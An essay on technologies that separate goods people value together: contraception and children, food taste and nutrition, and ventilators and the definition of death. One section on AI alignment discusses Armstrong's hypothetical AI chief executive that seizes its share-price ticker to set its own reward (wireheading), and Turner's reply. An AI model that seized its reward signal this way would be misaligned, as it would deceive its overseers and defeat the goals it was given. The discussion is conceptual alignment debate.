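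High birth rates in the past are poor evidence of how much people wanted children. UNFPA describes Anita Devi, a woman in Bihar, India, who married in the late 1990s. She wanted one or two children but had six because her husband and mother-in-law wanted more, especially a son. Births also overstate how many children people raised. According to Blanc, about half the children in eighteenth-century Europe died before age five, so a woman who bore six could expect to raise about three. The number of children people raise has fallen much less than the number of births.

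The number of children women want has changed as well. In 1963, 80 per cent of non-Catholic women at American colleges wanted at least three children, and 44 per cent wanted at least four. Ten years later, only 29 per cent wanted three or more, and almost 10 per cent wanted none. Goldin and Katz, who report these figures, think the women's answers reflected the trade-offs they were willing to make between family and career. If so, the later group may have valued children as much as the earlier one did, but would have had to give up more to have a third or fourth.

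Most people still want children. For UNFPA's 2025 report, the agency and the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries, which together have 37 per cent of the world's population. In every country, people most often wanted two children. Most people aged 50 and over will have no more children, so their answers show how closely the number they had matched the number they wanted.

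| Number of children compared with the ideal | Share of people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|
| Fewer | 31% |
| The same | 38% |
| More | 12% |
| Did not know or did not say | 19% |

People who had fewer children than they wanted outnumber those who had more by well over two to one. When UNFPA asked people who had or wanted children what had limited, or was likely to limit, the size of their families, 39 per cent mentioned money, 21 per cent unemployment or insecure work, and 19 per cent housing. Fourteen per cent mentioned the lack of a suitable partner, and 12 per cent mentioned trouble conceiving. In South Korea, which has the lowest fertility of the 14 countries surveyed, 58 per cent mentioned money.

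The survey shows that many people have fewer children than they would like, but also that people weigh children against other things. In the same list of reasons, 13 per cent said they had changed their minds and wanted fewer. The summary in UNFPA's press release, "lack of choice, not desire" (UNFPA, 2025), is therefore too simple. Someone who gives money as a reason may be unable to afford another child at all, or may prefer a larger home or an easier life, and the survey answer doesn't distinguish between these. People can also easily name an ideal number of children when nobody asks what they would give up for it.

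Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people no longer value children. This is enough to refute the strong version of the claim, because people value both sex and having children, and technology now in use lets whole populations keep having sex while having far fewer children.

The moderate version, which allows mild and correctable separations, fits this case better. Sex and children are diverging but not opposed, since a couple can have both. Most people who want a child can stop using contraception and try to conceive, but not indefinitely. According to Lyne, a cycle of IVF leads to a live birth about 30 per cent of the time for a woman of 35, 15 per cent at 40 and 10 per cent at 42. Even three cycles at 42 would succeed only about 27 per cent of the time, if each had the same independent chance. Georgina Chambers, one of the researchers behind the IVF estimates,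 warns that people may put off having children because they wrongly believe that IVF can easily solve the problem later. A society can correct this separation at any time, but a person who notices it too late may not be able to, and the loss is not mild for someone who badly wanted children.

### What evolution selected for

People debating AI often use contraception as an analogy. The argument is that evolution optimised humans to reproduce, that humans then became clever enough to enjoy sex without reproducing, and that an AI trained to have human values might similarly abandon them once it became capable enough. Yudkowsky has made an argument of this kind, in which evolution optimises for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps.

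*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes that evolution has the goal of maximizing genetic fitness. Suppose someone breeds moths for pale wings. After one generation, the gene variant for pale wings has left 45 copies for each original copy, and the variant for dark wings has left 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they only measure how strongly the breeder selected for pale wings. In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths spread in English cities when soot blackened their surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner.

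The same essay argues that sexual desire was never enough to produce children who survived. People also want to have children and to look after them, and they have always weighed these wishes against others. Long before modern contraceptives, some people limited their families through infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. On this view, people with contraceptives are using a better tool to make the same kind of decision their ancestors made. The essay treats this case as weak evidence that an AI would keep the values it was trained to have.

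The distinction between fitness and human values is sound. If people valued spreading their genes for its own sake, men would compete to donate sperm, and few couples would adopt a child or accept a donated egg. A fall in births lowers fitness, but by human standards it is a loss only if somebody wanted the children. The reassuring conclusion about AI doesn't follow so easily. Much the same desires that once led to six births per woman now often lead to two or fewer, because people have new ways to satisfy them separately. An AI could likewise produce very different results with the same values once it had more options.

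### Armstrong and Turner

Stuart Armstrong discussed contraception in an online exchange with Alex Turner. Armstrong's idea of model splintering describes how labels stop fitting when correlated features separate. Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward shapes what an agent wants without necessarily becoming what it wants.

Armstrong imagined an AI chief executive whose reward is its company's share price, as shown on a ticker. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once powerful enough, it takes control of the ticker and sets the price itself. Researchers call this *wireheading*, because the agent seizes its own reward signal. Armstrong suggested that contraception was similar. People used to value a bundle, "have children, enjoy sex", and once they could separate the two, the bundle became "enjoy sex".

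Turner denied that this was what had happened. In his view, different past experiences of reward gave people several desires, including one for sex and one for children. Wireheading is much more specific, and means that an agent pursues the reward process itself. A couple who use a condom are acting on a desire they have, not tampering with a signal meant to track how many children they have.

Turner is right about the mechanism. The share price was only a proxy for the company's value, whereas people don't value sex as a measure of how many children they have. Armstrong's account of the outcome is also too strong, because the wish for children stayed in the bundle. If only "enjoy sex" were left, millions of people would not go through IVF, and far fewer people over 50 would say they had wanted a larger family.

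But Armstrong also argues that people decide afterwards which part of a bundle was their true value, and Turner's objection doesn't apply to this claim. By today's standards, contraception looks mostly consistent with what people had always valued. Armstrong points out that some people still disagree strongly, and that a survey taken before contraception would have had mixed results. He thinks mixed results would have been especially likely if effective medical care in childbirth had arrived long before contraceptives, presumably because large families would then have been less dangerous for mothers.

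The history of France supports him. In the eighteenth century the clergy taught that sex was for procreation, while popular libertine novels celebrated it as a pleasure. The economist Romain Wacziarg speculates, in an article in the UCLA Anderson Review, that these novels helped make smaller families acceptable. It is not obvious that either side was describing what people had really valued all along. The change in how many children American college women wanted raises the same difficulty. A student in 1963 who hoped for four children might have seen the families of the 1980s as a sad decline, while a student in 1973 who wanted one or two would have seen nothing wrong with them.

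Armstrong and Turner agree that people cope fairly well when their concepts and values meet new conditions. Turner wants researchers to study the learning process that makes this possible. Armstrong doubts that this ability, which comes from evolution and experience of the actual world, would be enough to extend our values to a world shaped by superintelligence. Contraception was a gentle test of the ability because two hundred years passed between the first fall in French births and the approval of the pill, and Europeans had several generations to argue about what sex and children were for.

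## Taste and nourishment

People had less time to adjust to changes in food. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) reports that about 12 per cent of Americans had obesity in 1980 and almost 35 per cent in 2016. Obesity has many causes, but a common explanation is that companies learned to make food people enjoy without making it good for them. People value both the pleasure of eating and the health that a good diet supports, and a delicious meal is worth something even if it does nothing for the body. Pleasure and nourishment are therefore another fair test of the claim.

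### What taste used to indicate

Breslin (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Food Review and Human Taste*, attributes much of human taste to where our evolutionary ancestors lived and the nutrients they looked for there. Sweetness indicated simple sugars, which provide readily usable energy, in foods such as ripe fruit. A salty taste indicated sodium, which the body needs to keep its fluids in balance, and a fatty texture indicated concentrated energy. *Umami as an ‘Alimentary’ Taste* explains that strong bitterness was often a sign of poison and strong sourness was often a sign of decay. For people who were often short of food, liking sugar, salt and fat came close to liking what their bodies needed.

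The link between sweetness and nourishment depended on sweet foods containing sugar, and on foods with sugar also containing other useful things, such as fibre and vitamins. Industry could have changed either of these conditions.

Food processing has changed the link between taste and nutrients less than people often suppose. *Ultra-processed* foods are industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives, such as soft drinks, packaged cakes and many breakfast cereals. In *Taste of Modern Diets*, the correlation between sweetness and sugar content is 0.72 for unprocessed foods and 0.42 for ultra-processed ones. Sweetness therefore accounts for about half of the variation in sugar content among unprocessed foods and less than a fifth among ultra-processed ones. But the links between saltiness and sodium (0.84) and between fatty sensations and fat (0.74) are stronger in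 ultra-processed foods.

People can no longer infer from taste whether a meal will nourish them. In *The relationship between taste and nutrient content in commercially available foods*, Gibbons, Koelliker and colleagues asked trained tasters to rate the taste of 237 processed foods sold in the United States. Sweetness had a correlation of 0.70 with sugar but only 0.11 with energy, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

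### Refining, flavouring and sweeteners

Refining did the most to separate sugar, starch and fat from the other parts of the foods that contained them. Mills can remove the bran and germ from wheat, and sugar factories extract the sucrose from cane and discard the fibre. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (O'Neill, 2026) describes how manufacturers then combine refined starches, oils, protein extracts and syrups with flavours and colours. They can mix these in almost any proportion, and a flavouring can make a product taste of strawberries even if it contains none.

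Some proportions are especially attractive. People find foods that get their energy about equally from carbohydrate and fat more rewarding than foods with the same calories from mainly one of them. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, measure the balance with a blend index,

blend = 1 − |2x − 1|,

where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together. A food with an even split, such as a croissant, scores close to 1, and one with x = 0.9 scores 0.2. Cooks have combined the two for centuries, for instance by buttering bread, so manufacturers did not invent the mixture. They sell it ready-made.

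Artificial sweeteners separate a taste from its nutrient most completely. Aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so a trace of it can sweeten a drink while adding almost no energy. This separation may make taste and nourishment easier to reconcile, because someone who would otherwise drink sugar can have the sweetness without the calories. However, O'Neill calls the evidence on how sweeteners affect weight and blood sugar mixed and dependent on context.

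### Two feeding trials

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, had 20 adults live on a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers matched the diets for the calories, carbohydrate, fat, protein, sugar, salt and fibre they offered. They served about twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kilograms. Body fat rose by only 0.4 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and fell by 0.3 kilograms on the unprocessed one, so part of the change in weight was probably water.

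The participants found the two diets about equally pleasant but ate far more of the ultra-processed one. This counts against the simple explanation that people overeat industrial food because it tastes better. Outside a hospital, price may matter as much as taste. The ingredients for 2,000 kilocalories a day of the ultra-processed meals cost 106 dollars a week, compared with 151 dollars for the unprocessed meals.

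*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same thing would happen if both diets met British dietary guidelines. The participants were 55 staff of a London hospital who were overweight or obese and usually got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They received free minimally processed meals at home for eight weeks and ultra-processed meals for another eight, and half had the diets in the opposite order. People lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

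So ultra-processed food does not always make people gain weight, and can even help them lose some if it replaces a worse diet. The other health results were mixed. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed one.

In this trial, participants rated the healthier, minimally processed diet lower for flavour, and ten of the 55 withdrew while they were on it. Nobody withdrew while on the ultra-processed diet. Dicken and colleagues estimate that people would lose 9 to 13 per cent of their body weight in a year at the same pace on minimally processed food, and 4 to 5 per cent on ultra-processed food. That estimate is optimistic, because participants were already following the diet less closely. Those who started with the minimally processed diet reported keeping to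 it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had it second.

### Why people ate more

Hall and colleagues matched the two diets' energy density (calories per gram) only by counting drinks, and they dissolved extra fibre in the drinks for the ultra-processed diet. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram than the other meals. People also ate them faster, at 48 kilocalories a minute compared with 31. Either difference could lead people to consume more calories before feeling full.

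In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested whether eating speed affects how much people eat. They gave 41 adults in the Netherlands two diets for two weeks each, both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. One diet had foods whose texture makes people eat slowly, and the other had foods that people eat quickly. The diets had the same energy density, and people liked them equally. People ate 369 kilocalories a day less on the slow diet, and the effect lasted the full two weeks. Their weight did not differ between the diets, though they lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slow one. The slow diet also offered less fat, 22 per cent of energy against 33, so texture may not explain all of these differences.

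An earlier experiment in Singapore, which O'Neill describes, varied texture and processing separately. Fifty people ate four lunches and ate 21 to 26 per cent less when the food was hard, whether or not it was ultra-processed. Some homemade food, such as mashed potato, is softer than ultra-processed food such as vegetable crisps. If eating speed matters this much, some of the harm people attribute to processing comes from softness.

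Brunstrom and colleagues, who include Hall, offer a more surprising explanation. They suspect that people on the unprocessed diet were looking for vitamins and minerals. They reanalysed the meals from the 2019 trial, excluding snacks and drinks, and found that people ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet than on the ultra-processed one, but 330 kilocalories a day less. Just over half of that weight was food with less than one kilocalorie per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables. People left pasta, steak and cream on their plates while eating large helpings of spinach and green beans. Baby carrots and spinach, which fill the stomach with few calories, were the richest sources of vitamin A in the unprocessed meals, while French toast sticks and pancakes were the richest sources in the ultra-processed meals.

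If this is right, manufacturers who added vitamins to energy-rich food removed a reason to eat vegetables. Making two goods easier to get together, here energy and vitamins, can therefore make people more likely to miss a third, such as another benefit of vegetables.

The evidence is thin, however. The participants ate 99 per cent of the blueberries but only a quarter of the side salad, which suggests a taste for sweet fruit at least as much as a search for vitamins. Brunstrom and colleagues' statistical model uses the blend of carbohydrate and fat, and the share of each meal's energy that came from light foods, to account for about 88 per cent of the difference in calories. But that share falls automatically when someone eats more of anything else, so it partly reflects the calorie intake it is used to explain.

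### A disputed category

These explanations concern specific properties of food, and some researchers doubt that "ultra-processed" is a useful category at all. Most studies use a classification called NOVA, which puts sweets and fizzy drinks in the same group as wholegrain bread with an emulsifier. Rutigliani and colleagues describe a comparison of NOVA with three rival classifications, applied to the diets of 7,447 people in Spain. When people were ranked by their intake of highly processed food and divided into fifths, NOVA and each rival put fewer than a third of them in the same fifth. Heavier people ate more highly processed food according to NOVA, but not according to the other three.

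Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that the trials compared diets that differed in much more than processing. In a Danish trial with 43 men, for example, the ultra-processed diet had 51 grams of added sugar per 1,000 kilocalories and 5 grams of fibre, while the other diet had 2.5 grams of sugar and 19.5 of fibre. Nutritionists would expect the first diet to be worse regardless of who made it. Louie also criticises commentators for saying that the ultra-processed diet in the London trial caused "excess consumption", even though people lost weight on it.

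Rutigliani and colleagues go further and argue that the evidence does not establish that highly processed food causes obesity. They note that its share of the American diet stayed within a few per cent of its 1988 level while obesity nearly tripled. They also found that growth in its sales between 2009 and 2023 accounted for at most 5.3 per cent of the differences between countries in how much obesity rose, though they admit that sales are a crude measure of what people eat. These are good reasons to doubt that highly processed food alone explains the rise in obesity. But its share of the diet could have stayed about the same even if portions grew or recipes changed from year to year.

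They also dismiss Hall and colleagues' result as probably temporary, because people on the ultra-processed diet ate about 25 kilocalories less each day than the day before. If that continued, the difference between the diets would vanish within another two weeks. The weekly averages suggest that the difference was shrinking more slowly, from roughly 557 kilocalories a day in the first week to 459 in the second, and would take about another month to vanish. The trial ended, so nobody knows whether the decline would have continued. Forde and colleagues saw no such decline when they compared foods eaten slowly with foods eaten quickly.

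The trials show that people eat more when food is soft and dense in energy, at least for a few weeks, but they don't show that industrial processing is harmful in itself. This is good news for the relation between taste and nourishment, because a manufacturer can change a product's texture or energy density without making it less enjoyable.

### Less hunger and more obesity

Dicken and colleagues cite an estimate that three billion people now live with overweight or obesity. Nearly two-thirds of adults in Britain do. Hunger has become less common as obesity has risen. UNICEF estimated in 2025 that the share of 5- to 19-year-olds worldwide who were underweight had fallen from nearly 13 per cent in 2000 to 9.2 per cent, while the share with obesity had risen from 3 per cent to 9.4 per cent. It was the first time that more of them had obesity than were underweight.

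Cheap, durable food contributed to both changes, although higher incomes and less disease also reduced undernutrition. Rutigliani and colleagues say that without highly processed food, people would lose fortified products, which supply iron and folate that many diets lack, and preservatives, which prevent food poisoning and waste. O'Neill wants people in rich countries to eat less of it, but agrees that it may be better than the alternative where there is not enough to eat. The same fortified biscuits can nourish a hungry child and contribute to diabetes in a well-fed adult. In *Evolutionary Perspectives on Food and Human Taste*, Breslin (2017) similarly writes that taste matters for the billion people who cannot count on having enough food, while a liking for sugar, salt and fat contributes to obesity and diabetes among those with easy access to them.

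### Selection by sales

Food companies can make their customers ill without wanting to, because sales can select for a property that nobody knows matters. Suppose people like a soft cereal bar and a chewy one equally, but eat three soft bars in the time they take to eat two chewy ones. The soft bar sells better, so shops give it more space. The company then tries new versions and again keeps the best seller. After twenty rounds the bar may be very soft, although nobody at the company has ever measured how fast people eat.

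Pig farmers wanted their animals to gain weight. Brunstrom and colleagues describe how farmers used to supplement corn and soy with pasture, which provided vitamins but few calories. From the late 1940s they could add the vitamins to the feed instead, and the pigs ate more calories and grew faster. Food companies similarly combined energy and vitamins in products for people, but their aim was to sell breakfast foods, not to cause weight gain.

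Food companies that maximise sales take health into account only as far as it affects sales. A shopper knows at once whether a snack tastes good, but diabetes takes years to develop and no single snack causes it. Sales are therefore a good measure of taste, price and convenience but a poor measure of health. Goodhart's law applies to these companies, as it does to platforms that select for time spent.

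Health does have some influence, since many people buy products because of a health claim on the packet. Dicken and colleagues used food from British supermarkets to assemble an entire ultra-processed diet that met the official dietary guidelines. People could therefore eat tasty, convenient and reasonably healthy industrial food, but fewer than 0.1 per cent of British adults follow all those guidelines. Slower food need not cost much more, since the ingredients for Forde and colleagues' slow diet cost 37 euros a day and those for the fast diet 36. But a company whose customers ate 369 kilocalories a day less would probably sell less food.

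Governments have sometimes made tasty food less harmful. Manufacturers used to harden vegetable oils for margarine and pastries by a process that created trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. Denmark, the United States and Canada, among others, banned these fats, and people there can still buy pastries. Obesity has been much harder to reverse. England has had 14 government strategies against it since 1992, with little success, according to Dicken and colleagues.

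A condition that affects billions of people is not mild, and decades of failed strategies suggest that it is hard to correct. Obesity therefore counts against the moderate version of the claim more heavily than falling birth rates do. The main reservation is that governments may not have tried very hard. Dicken and colleagues note that many of the policies relied on individuals to change their behaviour and left the food supply as it was, so there may have been a remedy that nobody used.

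### Drugs that reduce appetite

Since 2021 doctors have had a much more effective treatment. Semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It reduces hunger and makes people feel full sooner. In the STEP 1 trial, 1,961 adults with overweight or obesity received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. Those on the drug lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight, compared with 2.4 per cent for those on the placebo. In a later trial of 17,604 people with overweight or obesity and existing heart disease, semaglutide also reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about a fifth.

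This looks like a repair, because people can live among the same shops and restaurants, eat food they like, and be healthier. But it lasts only as long as the treatment, since the drug changes people's appetite and not the food around them. Researchers followed some of the STEP 1 participants for a year after treatment stopped and found that they had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

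Semaglutide's effect on the pleasure of eating is less certain, because trials have measured weight much more carefully than enjoyment. In a small study, 30 people with obesity ate about a quarter less when they could eat freely after twelve weeks on the drug, and they reported fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty food. Many patients describe this as a relief from constant thoughts about food, but others say that they no longer look forward to meals. The first group loses little, because the drug removes a desire they would rather not have had. The second group regains health but loses the pleasure that industry had separated from health.

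The drug can also make appetite a less reliable guide to what the body needs. Someone who eats a quarter less of the same food gets a quarter less protein and iron as well as fewer calories. If their diet previously supplied just enough of these nutrients, it now supplies 75 per cent of what they need, and they may not feel hungry enough to notice. So patients on these drugs have more reason than before to care about what is in their food.

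Changing the food can reduce cravings too. In the London trial, people found it easier to resist the foods they craved after eight weeks of minimally processed meals, and the improvement was greater than on the ultra-processed diet. This took no injections, but participants needed someone to plan, cook and deliver all their meals, and almost a fifth still gave up.

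## The ventilator and the meaning of being alive

Unlike contraceptives and flavourings, which separated goods that people could already tell apart, the mechanical ventilator separated the parts of what most people had taken for a single good, being alive. A living person normally breathes, has a beating heart and can be conscious. Before ventilators became effective in the 1950s, hardly anyone had needed to decide which of these mattered most, because when the brain, heart or lungs failed completely, the others failed within minutes.

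### How one failure led to the others

The brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, sends the signals that make a person breathe. If an injury destroys it, breathing stops, the blood runs out of oxygen, and the heart stops. If the heart stops first, no oxygen reaches the brain, and the brain dies. A doctor who found no pulse and no breath could therefore be confident that the brain was dead or dying.

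A ventilator interrupts the first sequence by pushing air into the lungs. The heart needs oxygen but can beat without signals from the brain, so it keeps beating. The patient has warm skin, a pulse and a chest that rises and falls, but the brain no longer works. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* points out that heart-lung machines began interrupting the second sequence at about the same time, by circulating patients' blood while surgeons stopped the heart. That caused no comparable dispute about death, presumably because those patients woke up afterwards.

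In 1959 the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described a condition that ventilators had made possible, and named it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. According to *Brain death*, a clinical overview, the patients were comatose, could not breathe unaided, had no brainstem reflexes, and showed no electrical activity on an electroencephalogram.

### Why lawmakers became involved

Hospitals had two practical reasons to want such patients classed as dead. They had no accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator, and transplant surgeons needed organs that had not gone long without blood. When Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in South Africa in December 1967, no law recognised brain death. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* describes how his team turned off the donor's ventilator, waited for her heart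 to stop, and then waited five more minutes before a medical examiner pronounced her dead.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The committee's main stated reasons were the burden on patients and families and the cost to hospitals (Clinton, 2025, *Defining Death Anew*). A few months earlier, surgeons in Virginia had removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he reached hospital. His family had not consented, and sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead, which no American court had accepted before.

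By then Kansas had passed the first law on brain death, at the request of a transplant programme, and other states followed with different wording. By 1980 several model laws were competing, and lawyers worried that the same patient could be dead in one state and alive in another. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a single text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either "circulatory and respiratory functions" or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

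The commission chose not to explain why either loss amounts to death. Its executive director, Alexander Capron, and Leon Kass had earlier argued that a law should state general physiological standards without trying to settle the underlying concept. People who disagreed about the concept could then support the same law, and most states soon adopted it. Clinton thinks the vagueness now needs fixing but accepts that it worked at the time.

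### Which part counts

The commission avoided the disagreement about what has to end when a person dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* sets out the main positions. On the *whole-brain* view, which the Act follows for patients on ventilators, death requires the loss of all the brain's functions. One argument for this view is that a decapitated body would be dead even if machines kept its blood moving. Another is that the brain integrates the organs into one organism, so without it only a collection of working parts remains.

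The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged the second argument with evidence. Bodies without a working brain can digest food, heal wounds and fight infections, and a few have grown, gone through puberty or sustained a pregnancy. In 1998 he reported 175 cases in which the body survived for at least a week. According to *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*, 28 of them lasted more than a month and four more than a year. Defenders of the argument reply that these processes do not integrate the organism in the relevant sense, but it is hard to define that sense without assuming that the brain is essential.

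The *brainstem* view, which developed in Britain, requires the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness and of the capacity to breathe unaided. It matches what doctors test. In many patients who meet the usual tests, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, still directs the release of a hormone that controls the body's water balance. By a literal reading of the American Act, these patients have not lost "all functions", though some defenders of the whole-brain view dismiss the hormone release as mere activity rather than a function.

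On the *higher-brain* view, a person dies when they permanently lose consciousness. Many philosophers hold this view because they think a person is essentially a being who can have experiences. But it implies that someone who breathes unaided and has cycles of sleep and waking is dead if awareness can never return. No country has adopted it, and doctors have no reliable test for whether the loss of consciousness is permanent. On the *circulatory* view, a person is alive for as long as blood circulates and the body resists decay. This is hard to reconcile with the imaginary case of a severed head that machines keep conscious, because the head is surely alive even though the organism as a whole is gone.

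| Patient | Whole-brain | Brainstem | Higher-brain | Circulatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, breathing and brain all stopped hours ago | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| No brain function, blood circulating on a ventilator | Dead | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| The same, but the brain still controls a hormone | Alive (disputed) | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Can never be conscious again, but breathes unaided | Alive | Alive | Dead | Alive |

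Before ventilators, nearly every death belonged in the first row, so people could hold any of these views without discovering that they disagreed with each other. Similarly, the children Alexander describes could learn different concepts of happiness from the same ordinary cases.

Orthodox Jews and Muslims are also divided among themselves over whether brain death counts as death. New Jersey lets people refuse, on religious grounds, to be declared dead by brain criteria. Japan uses the circulatory standard unless a person has chosen the brain-based one in order to donate organs.

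### Jahi McMath

In December 2013 Jahi McMath, aged 13, had throat surgery at a children's hospital in Oakland, California. She bled heavily afterwards, her brain lost its oxygen supply, and doctors declared her brain-dead. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* explains that her family objected because, as Christians, they believed that death comes when the heart stops, and hers was still beating. The hospital's chief medical officer reportedly told them that she was "dead, dead, dead" (quoted by Peter Singer and Charles Camosy in Project Syndicate's *When Do We Die?*). A judge applied California's version of the Act and ruled for the doctors.

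After California issued a death certificate, the family took her to New Jersey, where the religious exemption made her legally alive again. *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021), which Shewmon wrote with a colleague, reports that doctors there treated her as a comatose patient for four and a half years, during which she began to menstruate. She died in June 2018 after liver failure, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

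The doctors, the judge and the family would presumably have agreed that a relative of Jahi's whose heart had stopped the day before was dead. They disagreed about Jahi because she still had one part of what they all called being alive but, according to the tests, had permanently lost the other.

The facts of her case are also in dispute. Shewmon came to believe that she had regained minimal consciousness. *When does life end?* reports that he thought she had never been brain-dead, because a flow of blood too faint to detect had preserved some of her brain. In The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog says that nobody correctly diagnosed as brain-dead has ever had any neurological recovery. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors would probably treat any recovery as proof of a wrong diagnosis. Still, the family thought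 in 2013 that a beating heart was enough for her to be alive, so their objection did not depend on Shewmon's theory.

*The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life* describes a 2025 case in Georgia that involved no such dispute about the brain. Doctors declared a pregnant 30-year-old nurse brain-dead in February. The hospital kept her body working because of the state's abortion law, although her family had not asked for this and described it as torture. In June surgeons delivered her son, who weighed 1 pound 13 ounces, and the hospital withdrew support four days later. The two sides' positions were the reverse of those in Oakland, where the family wanted the machine on and the hospital wanted it off. In both states the outcome depended on what people took the law to require.

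The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argues in a discussion published by HCPLive (2026) that cultures drew the line between life and death in different places even before ventilators. Some waited for the ancestors to gather before declaring that a soul had departed. But the body's decay soon settled any doubt about whether someone was dead, and a ventilator can delay that decay for years.

### The revision that stalled

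In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, set up a committee to revise the Act. More than 100 experts took part. One proposal would have let doctors declare death even if the brain still regulated hormones. According to a survey by NYU Langone, patient groups wanted hospitals to obtain the family's consent before disconnecting a ventilator after a declaration of death, and medical organisations opposed this. The commission paused the work indefinitely in 2023. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who held the committee's senior posts, write in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that a broadly acceptable definition would need more time. OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) reports a further worry that a new text would leave the states with a patchwork of laws.

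*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, attributes the deadlock to the discovery that a body can live for years after brain death, which contradicted the scientific case for the original Act. The discovery removed one reason for the rule without showing what should replace it. Someone who cares about the living body will cite Shewmon's cases to show that the patients are alive, but someone who cares about consciousness can accept every case and still think they are dead.

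Shapiro and Roberts thought speakers could deal with a divided concept by coining new terms, such as "gestational mother". "Brain-dead" is such a term, but it did not end the argument, because a surgeon who removes a heart needs to know whether that is homicide. Some philosophers would let each person choose a definition of death in advance, as New Jersey does to a limited extent. Critics object that the victim's beliefs about death could then determine whether an attacker had committed murder or assault.

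The old wording therefore still stands in most states, and families are challenging it at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the parents of a two-year-old girl sued a Texas hospital to stop doctors from examining her for brain death at all (Ma, 2026, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*). Elsewhere governments are standardising practice. *Death pluralism* counts at least 83 countries with protocols for brain death. In October 2026 India's government asked its states to make hospitals follow uniform rules, under which four doctors certify brainstem death after two sets of tests (Mehta, 2026, *Centre Asks States To Ensure Uniform Brain Stem Death Certification Guidelines*).

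### Restarting the circulation

Surgeons also take organs from people who die when their hearts stop. After a decision to withdraw life support, doctors wait for the heart to stop, usually wait another five minutes, and declare death. They could often still restart the heart. Defenders of the practice say the loss of heartbeat is *permanent*, meaning the heart will not restart by itself and nobody will restart it.

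Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) makes this reasoning harder to apply. Minutes after death is declared, surgeons block the vessels that supply the head and use a pump to restore blood flow to the donor's organs, which keeps the organs in better condition. If death is the end of brain function, the donor stays dead as long as no blood reaches the brain, but if death is the end of circulation, the pump has reversed the death. "It's taking organs from people who are no longer dead," the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross told NPR in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). Surgeons who defend NRP must therefore say which of the Act's two criteria is the basic one, a choice the commission avoided in 1981.

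Even on the brain-based view, the method must keep blood from reaching the brain. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, reported signs of life in some donors when blood got back to the brain. In response, the American transplant network approved its first national rules for NRP on 6 November 2026, to take effect on 6 December. They require surgeons to clamp the vessels leading to the brain and also cut openings in them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away. Morgan doubts that this adds much protection, since most surgeons already do both. *Thoraco-abdominal normothermic regional perfusion does not restore cerebral blood flow* tested the method on nine pigs and found no blood flow inside the skull and no electrical activity in the brain. That supports the method, but nine animals are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

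Britain stopped using NRP for organs in the chest in 2020 because of ethical concerns but still uses it for organs in the abdomen, while Spain and the United States use it for both. Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, argues that it is morally required wherever feasible. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die every day because of the shortage.

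### A rare separation

Thumma and colleagues report that doctors determine death by brain criteria in about 2 per cent of American hospital deaths and fewer than one in 200 American deaths overall. With roughly three million deaths a year, that is fewer than 15,000 people, most of whom stay on a ventilator only briefly afterwards. Brain death does not refute the strong version of the claim, because that version concerns lasting conditions that affect many people.

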